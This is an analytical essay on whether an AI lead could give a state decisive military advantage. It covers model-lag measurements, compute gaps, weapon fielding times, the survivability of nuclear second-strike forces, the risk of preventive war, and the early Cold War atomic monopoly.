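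Secrecy works against all of this, but it protects a discovery only until someone else makes it. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered it and kept it secret for years, until other researchers found it independently and published. AI could shorten that period, because a follower's AI might work out a physical principle or an algorithm that the leader has been guarding, without theft. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that inventors might come to prefer trade secrets to patents for this reason, since a patent tells competitors how the invention works.

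A developer can also keep its best model for its own use. Competitors can't distil a model they can't access, and they may not know it exists. OpenAI solved its ten mathematics problems with a version of GPT-6 Astra that it had not yet released, so for a while its researchers had a better model than any customer did. This is probably the cheapest way to preserve a lead, apart from the forgone sales.

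### Discoveries that nobody outside can see

Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make significant discoveries inside a data centre with very little visible from outside. Large advances have so far needed many people, whose publications, travel and equipment orders gave rival states some warning.

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, but what its chips are working on is easier to hide. The same building could be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to look for ways to detect submarines in the afternoon, and it would look the same from the air.

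Research is easier to keep secret when more of it is thinking rather than building and testing. A state could take a codebreaking method from first idea to working program inside one building. It could also design a submarine detector in secret, but it would then have to build one and take it to sea, where other navies might notice. AI can speed up thinking more than physical work, so the fields it can speed up most are also those in which a leader could most easily hide its lead. A rival who knows this may suspect a lead that doesn't exist.

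### How far apart the developers are

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better, based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

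The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Companies also don't always release their most capable closed models, and Epoch AI can score only models that enough people have tested.

Open-weight models' lag in hacking has been getting shorter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got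 as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against applying the results to other abilities.

Shortly afterwards AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that in the same 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well short of the best American models at 28.5. In a test of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' results reflect what they can do rather than what the public can get from them.

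Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, disagrees that China is months behind. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as writing, after the release of Kimi K3, that China had caught up. His view has some support, because only the two newest American models scored higher on one widely used index of general ability. But the same model's results on hacking tests make his conclusion hard to accept, at least for hacking. A developer can also tune a model more easily for a public index than for a government's private test.

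Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary with the test and the date:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and that the lag has varied between four months and 14.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's short hacking tasks put the same model five months behind.
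- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap might reach nine months, because of tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

A figure that sounds much smaller comes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The Next Web (2026) reported that by March the gap there between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", with scores of 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means little because it depends on where the scale starts. On the usual reading of such scores, a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That margin is small in everyday use, but it does not show how many months the Chinese developer needs to close it.

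If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would become a gap of about five years of normal progress, and a 14-month lead would become a gap of ten and a half years. Even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would become a gap of only 18 years. On present evidence, the United States is not far enough ahead to open a gap of 20 to 30 years unless the acceleration goes well beyond tenfold. These estimates assume that both countries start using each generation of AI for research equally soon after they have it, which no one has measured.

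### Compute as a national advantage

The United States and China are much further apart in compute than in models. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. An estimate by Ben Cottier, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, gives Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Spending will not close the gap soon. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the big American technology companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion.

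China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian pointed out in 2026 that it still cannot turn this into AI computing because it lacks advanced chips and memory. Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips, so the American government can restrict their supply. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and that the chips China could already make were good enough. He also thought China could outbuild the United States, since in ten years it had added about as much generating capacity as the whole American grid had. He may yet be proved right if Chinese factories catch up.

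A 16-fold advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of around seven months. The advantage may matter more once AI does a larger share of the research, since a country could then use more chips to do more research. But Chinese models are often much cheaper to run, so the effective advantage may be smaller than 16-fold. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

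### Why a lag in models is not a lag in weapons

Suppose the state with worse AI started five years ahead in some branch of manufacturing. If AI made research there ten times faster, a seven-month lead in AI would let the other state gain a little over five years of normal progress on its rival, so it would just about catch up. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the same lead would gain it seven months, leaving it more than four years behind.

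China starts from a strong position in industry. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Fortune* that the country installs more industrial robots than any other and leads in AI patents and publications. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that Chinese models lag by several months or more, but also described national programmes to use AI in manufacturing and scientific research. If those programmes succeed, China could get more out of a slightly worse model than the United States gets out of the best one.

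Armed forces may be slow to use the AI they are given. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. In cyber operations the delay could be short because the model does much of the work itself, so AISI's measurements are closer to the military lag than a general index is. For ships and missiles, a few months' difference between models could matter little because design and production take years.

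### From a company's lead to a state's

Companies own the most capable models, and a company's lead can be much smaller than its country's. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. An American government that could draw on any of the three companies would therefore have a more secure lead than any one of them had.

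Governments did not pay for most of this work and do not automatically control it. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. A government can obtain the results by contract, the same way it buys aircraft. The contract might let it run a model on its own secure machines, or use the model some months before other customers. But the company still decides what to sell and to whom, and its engineers can object to the work.

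Governments can legally compel cooperation that they would otherwise have to buy. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gave presidents the power to make companies fill government orders before private ones, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep a patent application secret. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Export controls on chips, by contrast, protect a country's lead without giving its government access to the models.

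A government could also take a company over. President Truman tried this with the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do it. A ruler who faced no independent courts would find it easier. But an AI company would be harder to take over successfully than a steel mill, because much of its lead depends on people who know how to build the next model. If they resigned, the government would still have the current model, but its lead would run out within months.

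Each of these routes takes time, and the delay shortens the lead. Pruet and colleagues propose that analysts track "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a government's decision to use the country's computing for a national purpose until that capacity is running. In an invented example, American companies are seven months ahead, the American government needs nine months to start using a new model for military research, and the Chinese government needs three. The American government's lead is then 7 − 9 + 3 = 1 month. At a tenfold acceleration, that one-month lead becomes a gap of nine months of normal progress, while the companies' seven-month lead would become a gap of more than five years.

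## How a technological lead becomes military power over other states

A discovery gives a state power over others only when its armed forces have something they can use and know how to use it. If researchers learn how to hide an aircraft from radar, engineers still have to build a prototype, and factories have to make the aircraft in quantity. Then pilots have to learn to fly it, planners have to decide what to use it for, and commanders have to coordinate it with their other forces.

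### From discovery to usable force

The American F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, went through these steps quickly. In 1975 engineers at Lockheed found a way to calculate how much radar energy an aircraft made of flat panels would reflect. A prototype flew in 1977 and the first squadron was ready in 1983. The F-35, which three American services and many allies now fly, took much longer. Its prototype flew in 2000, its first squadron was ready in 2015, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in 2024.

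| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Stealth, from the method of calculation to the first flight | 2 years |
| First squadron | F-117, from the prototype's first flight | 6 years |
| First squadron | F-35, from the prototype's first flight | 15 years |
| Whole fleet | F-117, from the first squadron to the last of 59 aircraft | 7 years |
| Training | A fighter pilot in the US Air Force | about 2 years |
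| Doctrine | Tanks, from their first use in 1916 to the fall of France in 1940 | 24 years |
| Command | Radar in Britain, from the first trial in 1935 to the network that directed fighters in 1940 | 5 years |

The steps overlap, so their times cannot simply be added together. A fair estimate for a large new weapon is eight to fifteen years from discovery to a first usable unit. A state in a hurry can move faster. The US Navy began its Polaris programme for submarine-launched missiles in December 1956 and had the first armed submarine on patrol in November 1960. Software and small drones can reach the front much sooner, because software needs no factory and small drones need only a simple one.

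Doctrine, the agreed way of using a weapon, can take the longest to develop. Britain invented the tank, but the German army worked out how to use tanks in large, fast formations with radios and air support. It beat France in 1940 even though the French and British had at least as many tanks. The defence analyst Paul Scharre notes that in 1913, a decade after the first flight, armed forces were only beginning to adopt aircraft, mostly for reconnaissance.

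This history supports former navy secretary Richard Danzig's view that adoption matters more than invention. He told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee thought that leaders already had enough information about AI but did not yet believe it in their gut. AI could shorten the early steps by replacing some prototypes with simulations, but it is harder to see how it would make officers quicker to give up the methods they built their careers on.

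Fielding delays do not in themselves shorten a lead. If two states each need eight years to field a weapon and one starts seven months earlier, it also finishes seven months earlier. But the leader can't build much in those seven months. Lockheed made seven or eight F-117s a year, so a seven-month lead would have meant four or five aircraft. The rival also has eight years to learn about the weapon and prepare a defence.

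Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expects robots to remove this limit. He argues that once robots can build factories that make more robots, the leading state's economy could grow by tens of per cent a year and produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. This is possible in principle, but the first such factories would also have to go through the steps in the table.

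### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that better technology can decide a war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and months to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times the strength of a dug-in defender, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He credits guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. This technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, though not beyond Iraqi understanding, and he thinks a lead in superintelligence could open a similar gap.

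The political scientist Stephen Biddle explained the same result differently in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, an extraordinarily low rate even compared with earlier one-sided wars. Biddle argued that technology alone could not explain this, because American marines in older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles also had very few losses. He attributed much of the outcome to Iraqi mistakes. Crews parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which marked their positions but didn't stop shells, instead of digging them into the ground. They also failed to post sentries far enough forward to warn of an attack.

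Biddle ran computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, varying technology and skill separately. American losses rose sharply when he removed the Americans' best equipment, and also when he kept it but corrected the Iraqis' mistakes. He concluded that the two factors had combined, because the new weapons made mistakes far more damaging and the Iraqis made many. A skilled army facing the same weapons would have had much lower losses.

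If Biddle is right, the ratio of 97 to one reflects a modern army fighting a badly trained one, and we should not expect the same ratio against a competent rival 20 years behind. Negele and colleagues report similar criticism of the comparison, based also on Iraq's low morale, poor command structure and isolation. They accept that a few "wonderweapons" have existed, arguably including the tank, stealth and the machine that broke the Enigma code, but consider them historically rare.

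But AI could widen a gap in skill as well as in equipment. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks good but turns out badly several decisions later. An army might shift its supplies to a port that seems safer, then discover five decisions later that the enemy can cut it off there. A planner who can see six decisions ahead can set that trap for one who sees only four. If AI gave one side this ability, that side could lead a well-trained opponent into the kind of errors that the Iraqis made on their own. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do this in a real war, where information is poor and the other side lies.

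### Decisive strategic advantage and the second strike

Decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Beating Iraq in 100 hours does not meet that definition. The hardest rival to overcome is one with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. For such rivals, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

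Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined this question in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that November, they explained that superiority in other areas may not be enough for one nuclear power to coerce another, because the side that cares more and will run greater risks tends to prevail, even if it is much weaker. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russian leaders consider vital.

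They list three ways an attacker could take away a rival's second strike: destroy all its weapons before they launch, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

The first is difficult mainly because the attacker has to find everything. Suppose a rival has eight missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting all eight is

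0.95^8 ≈ 0.66.

If the rival also has 100 missile launchers on trucks and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of destroying everything in both forces is then about 24 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all the launchers alone, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

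In practice, the chances of success against each submarine would not be independent. A sensor that worked against one would probably work against others, which would help the attacker, but a decoy that fooled the sensor once might fool it everywhere. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the actual targets, so a president would have to act on a computer's estimate of its own reliability.

### The submarine example

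Pruet and colleagues' best-known example is the Columbia class, the submarines that will carry much of the American nuclear deterrent for most of this century. They suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Before the last of the twelve boats is first deployed, the science would then be fifty years past the level expected when that boat retires.

The arithmetic works if one fills in the dates. Let T be the year of the last boat's first deployment, and let it serve for the planned 42 years. Science in year T reaches the level that would normally arrive in 2030 + 10 × (T − 2030). The boat retires in T + 42, so science is ahead by

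9 × (T − 2030) − 42 years.

For a first deployment in 2040, this gives 48 years, close to their fifty. For 2042, which is nearer the navy's schedule, it gives 66. The result depends heavily on how much research speeds up. For a 2042 deployment, research has to run at at least 4.5 times its normal speed for science to pass the retirement level before the boat sails. At three times normal speed, it falls 18 years short.

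The example measures scientific progress, but a navy needs time to turn discoveries into sensors. If that takes eight years, the sensors in service during the submarine's first patrol in 2042 would use discoveries from 2034, when science had reached the level it would otherwise reach in 2070. Without AI, the sensors in service when the submarine retired in 2084 would use the science of 2076. The submarine would therefore face sensors on its first patrol almost as good as its designers expected at the end of its life. A year later the sensors would be better than that, so the delay only postpones the problem.

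The example depends on other assumptions too:

- The speed-up is tenfold from the start and covers trials at sea as well as calculation.
- A century of normal progress in sensing would actually make submarines easy to find, which physics may not allow.
- Research on hiding submarines stands still. If it speeds up as much as research on finding them, the boat's owner can fit quieter machinery or release better decoys.

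Pruet and colleagues have in mind the use of superconductors to detect submarines. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. Existing superconductors need intense cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI programs have shown promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, but there is no confirmed breakthrough.

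Distance would limit even a detector made from a perfect material. The magnetic disturbance from a hull weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector must be 1,000 times more sensitive to work from ten times as far away. Present detectors work within about a kilometre. One that worked at ten kilometres would cover about 120 square miles, so covering ten million square miles of ocean would take more than 80,000 of them, and a rival would notice a state laying that many. The system would also have to combine their readings, distinguish submarines from wrecks and decoys, and direct a weapon to each boat before it moved away.

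Winter-Levy describes a more gradual method, in which AI combines faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that detect wakes. He doubts it would be reliable enough, because seawater blocks radar, shipping is making the oceans noisier, and a navy can play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years. The Cold War is a partial counterexample, because the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, yet the Navy never came close to being able to sink them all at once.

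Launchers on trucks are a better target for AI, because the United States already collects more satellite images and radio signals than its analysts can examine. Computers could sort through them and greatly reduce the area to search. Defenders can respond cheaply with netting over roads, dummy launchers, and faster trucks. A country can therefore protect its deterrent without matching the leader's AI.

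### Missile defence, cyberattack and drones

Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders intercepted 99 per cent of what he counts as 300 missiles, though more than half were slow drones. If the warheads had been nuclear, the remaining 1 per cent would still have caused three nuclear explosions.

Intercontinental missiles are much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour of launch. Suppose a defender faces 300 warheads and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing five interceptors at each warhead would take 1,500 interceptors, and the expected number of warheads that get through would be 300 × 0.2^5, or about 0.1. If the attacker adds ten decoys for every warhead and the defender can't tell them apart, the defender has to shoot at 3,300 objects and needs 16,500 interceptors.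 Software that recognised the decoys would bring that back to 1,500, so AI could help the defender a great deal.

The attacker knows this too, and can disguise its decoys in tests so that the defender's AI learns the wrong signs. It can also avoid the defence, as Russia plans to with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Construction on that scale would be visible for years before the shield gave any protection.

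A cyberattack could go from discovery to use much faster, and the defender would not see it coming. Lalwani says the American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts, and that many are already vulnerable. But an attacker who breaks in early may have to stay hidden for months, and a defender who finds the intrusion might take it for the start of a war. The attacker can also test its software only on copies of the network, which are only as accurate as its spies' information.

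Stopping commanders from giving orders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as the Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might help by giving the attacker time to hunt for weapons, but would not be enough to win by itself.

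With drones, numbers matter as much as technology. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre explained in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones there need a pilot at the other end of a radio link. An enemy can defeat them by jamming that link. AI that can fly a drone without a pilot removes this weakness and lets a few people launch thousands at once.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines the competition between quantity and quality. ScienceBlog describes an example in which a swarm of 950 cheap drones beats a smaller number of better ones. The example uses a mathematical model from the First World War era, apparently Frederick Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number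 of units. For 300 drones to match 950, each would have to be (950/300)², or about ten times, as effective.

The law assumes that every drone can attack every other, so it overstates the larger swarm's advantage. Even so, it suggests that a country with the best AI and few factories could lose to one with slightly worse AI and many factories. This matters for a contest between the United States, which leads in models, and China, which leads in industrial robots. Aschenbrenner's idea of tiny drones that infiltrate an enemy's territory and sabotage its nuclear weapons would require both quality and numbers, as well as long-lasting batteries and a way past physical barriers.

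### What the studies conclude about nuclear deterrence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike forces to survive if AI advances gradually, because each side would have time to hide its weapons better as the other improves at finding them. They are less sure about a sudden advance. In their view, the outcome depends on whether the leader gains new abilities faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, the rivals are vulnerable for a period. They add that better analysis of existing intelligence could create such a period without anyone noticing, because ships and missile bases would look no different.

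Most of the RAND work also casts doubt on a decisive advantage. Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe, conclude that nobody should treat an upheaval in the military balance as inevitable. Edward Geist, a RAND specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that AI will be at least as useful for deception as for detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", which would leave deterrence intact. Burdette and his colleagues advise the American military to use AI to deceive opponents, field forces in large numbers, strengthen cyber defence and give local commanders more freedom, which suggests that they don't expect AI to make the battlefield transparent.

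RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), also published in *Foreign Affairs*, advises governments to plan for crises that AI might cause this decade, however much they doubt the technology. It takes no position on how powerful AI will become. Its advice is consistent with thinking that deterrence will probably hold, since even a small chance of failure would justify a good deal of preparation.

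Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large enough lead could undo mutual assured destruction. He and the sceptics differ mainly in how large a lead they assume. Measured leads of about seven months support the sceptics, because they give a leader little time to build a sensor network before its rival starts on countermeasures. Years of undisputed leadership and a very large acceleration would support Pimpale's argument.

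Academics and American governments have also tended to disagree about how complete an attack has to be. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that it is worth being able to limit the damage. Pimpale's definition depends on what counts as "unacceptable damage", and no sensor or algorithm can determine what a leader will accept. A leader willing to lose two cities would have a decisive advantage sooner than one unwilling to lose any.

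### War before any advantage exists

Pruet and colleagues show how fear alone could cause a war. They imagine two nations, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The lagging nation must either attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI come gradually, it loses little by waiting and would lose more by attacking. If AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may look like the smaller loss.

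A simple inequality captures the choice. Let D be the harm that the weaker state expects if its rival gains a decisive advantage, p the probability it gives to that outcome, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and c the cost of the attack. The attack looks worthwhile if

s × p × D > c.

As an invented example, let D be 100, c be 20 and s be one half. The state attacks if it thinks p is above 40 per cent. If gains are gradual and D is only 20, the left side cannot exceed 10, so the state has no reason to attack.

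D and p are beliefs that could be wrong, so the inequality can hold whatever the leader has actually achieved. If outsiders cannot see what a data centre is being used for, a rival may give p a high value simply because it cannot rule out the danger. Fear of a lead could then start a war even if the lead never came to anything. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the related point that an enemy AI that could reliably locate a state's submarines would erode that state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, even if no attack took place.

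The main restraint on an attack is c, the losses the attacker expects to suffer. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres risks nuclear retaliation, which could harm the attacker as much as the rival's advantage would have. Sabotage brings smaller losses, and some strategists have proposed it as a form of deterrence. Preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, have been rare. American officials discussed one against the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s but did not carry it out.

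Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that would make a preventive attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer as yes, the race makes war more likely, if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because an official who learns how much is at stake can prepare but may also become more willing to attack.

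A state has less reason to attack now if it thinks it has time to catch up or to protect its submarines. Horowitz (2026) tentatively suggests that the more confidence nuclear states have in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A state that fears for its deterrent may take more risks, for example by giving junior officers authority to launch weapons in case an attack cuts off its leaders. This protects its deterrent but makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

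The Institute for Law & AI argues that if very capable AI does not disrupt nuclear deterrence, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If it does, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. The leading state would then face the most danger from its rivals just before it became safe from them.

### Harmful uses abroad

A state with a technological lead would probably try coercion first, because coercion needs only a believable threat. It may not work against a nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength and still cannot make it do much against its will. Aschenbrenner imagines forms of pressure that get around nuclear deterrence, such as swarms of drones that could kill every opposing leader and their families. Making such a threat would be very dangerous,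 because the threatened government could respond with nuclear weapons while it still had them.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may be bluffing, but a machine programmed to launch under certain conditions would launch automatically. If it misreads those conditions, nobody may be able to stop it.

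Conquest is a more realistic danger for most of the world. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and alliances protect some others, but many countries have neither. An advantage far too small to disarm Russia could be enough to overrun a neighbour. People whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would make wars politically easier to start and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government that sends machines instead of its own young people has fewer deaths to justify to the public.

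Victory in battle does not guarantee control afterwards. American forces had far better technology than their opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars after years of trying to impose a political settlement. Watching a hostile population has always taken many soldiers, and voters at home get tired of the losses. AI surveillance and armed robots might ease both problems, in which case those two defeats would be a poor guide to what a future conqueror could hold.

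The last danger is new weapons of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner suggests these could include engineered diseases, insect-sized drones that carry poison, and weapons a thousand times more destructive than today's, though he admits that a century of progress is hard to picture. A state that had both a new disease and the only cure could threaten other states with the disease without fearing it. The same research might produce vaccines that work against any such disease, but a defender would have to make and distribute enough doses in time, and the attacker chooses when to begin.

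A state could build such weapons without leading in AI. The American government assesses that North Korea has a national programme to develop biological weapons but only limited ability in genetic engineering. Aschenbrenner thinks a shortage of leading scientists may be holding the programme back. If so, a stolen model could help North Korea more than it would help a country that already has thousands of biologists, although North Korea would still need laboratories and chips. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether advanced AI will mainly change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors the means of destruction. A long lead and tight security against theft make the first more likely than the second.

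## What the early Cold War shows

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Few periods are a better test of whether a technological lead gives a state power over others. Pruet and colleagues compare the early Cold War with AI, pointing out that several powerful technologies arrived at once and that governments needed decades, and whole new academic disciplines, to work out how to live with them. Even then there were close calls and a great deal of luck. They use the comparison to argue for a large, coordinated research effort that would leave less to luck.

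Other writers use the same history for other purposes. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and argues for détente and arms control between the United States and China. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws lessons for AI treaties from the failure of the first plan for nuclear control and the partial success of later ones. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study how officials and scientists tried to govern the atomic bomb. They warn that the period is a single observation and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they pay more attention to how people reasoned than to what happened in the end.

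### Four years of monopoly

The American bomb project began partly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, although the German programme never got far. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, then bombed Hiroshima three weeks later and Nagasaki three days after that. It built bombs slowly for the next few years.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
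|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |

The American figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures are outside estimates from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher American numbers for the early years, such as 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949. On either count, the United States had a few dozen bombs or fewer until 1948, even though it had a nuclear monopoly.

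Hardly anyone in Washington knew how few atomic bombs the United States had. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a military plan of January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs when about seven existed. President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947. Congress knew even less. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces the speech.

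### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the secret-police chief who ran the project immediately telephoned an observer who had watched American tests in 1946 and asked whether the explosion looked the same. The explosions should have looked alike, because the Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described that bomb to Soviet agents in 1945.

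The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. On that estimate, espionage shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. The Soviet Union still needed its own mines, reactors and factories, and may have spent more on them than the Americans had.

The American government also gave information away. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked and how the project had developed it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was otherwise strict about secrecy, supported publication because he thought the report would mark the limit of what could safely be said. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the American reactors. Groves cut the passage from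 the second edition, and Soviet readers could see the cut by comparing the two.

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last much longer. *JOE-1* (2009), a documentary history of the test's detection, reports that analysts thought a Soviet bomb unlikely before mid-1953, though possible by mid-1950. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The CIA's 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* projected that the Soviets would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, and at most 50 if it came in 1950. The actual stockpile in 1955 was probably about 200 bombs.

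The analysts did not know how much the spies had taken. They also thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium and could not work on all the parts of a bomb at once. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* adds that the CIA was tracking Soviet production of heavy water, one of two materials that can be used to make plutonium, without knowing that Soviet scientists had chosen the other, graphite. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, records that repeated investigations condemned the office responsible, which the CIA closed in late 1950.

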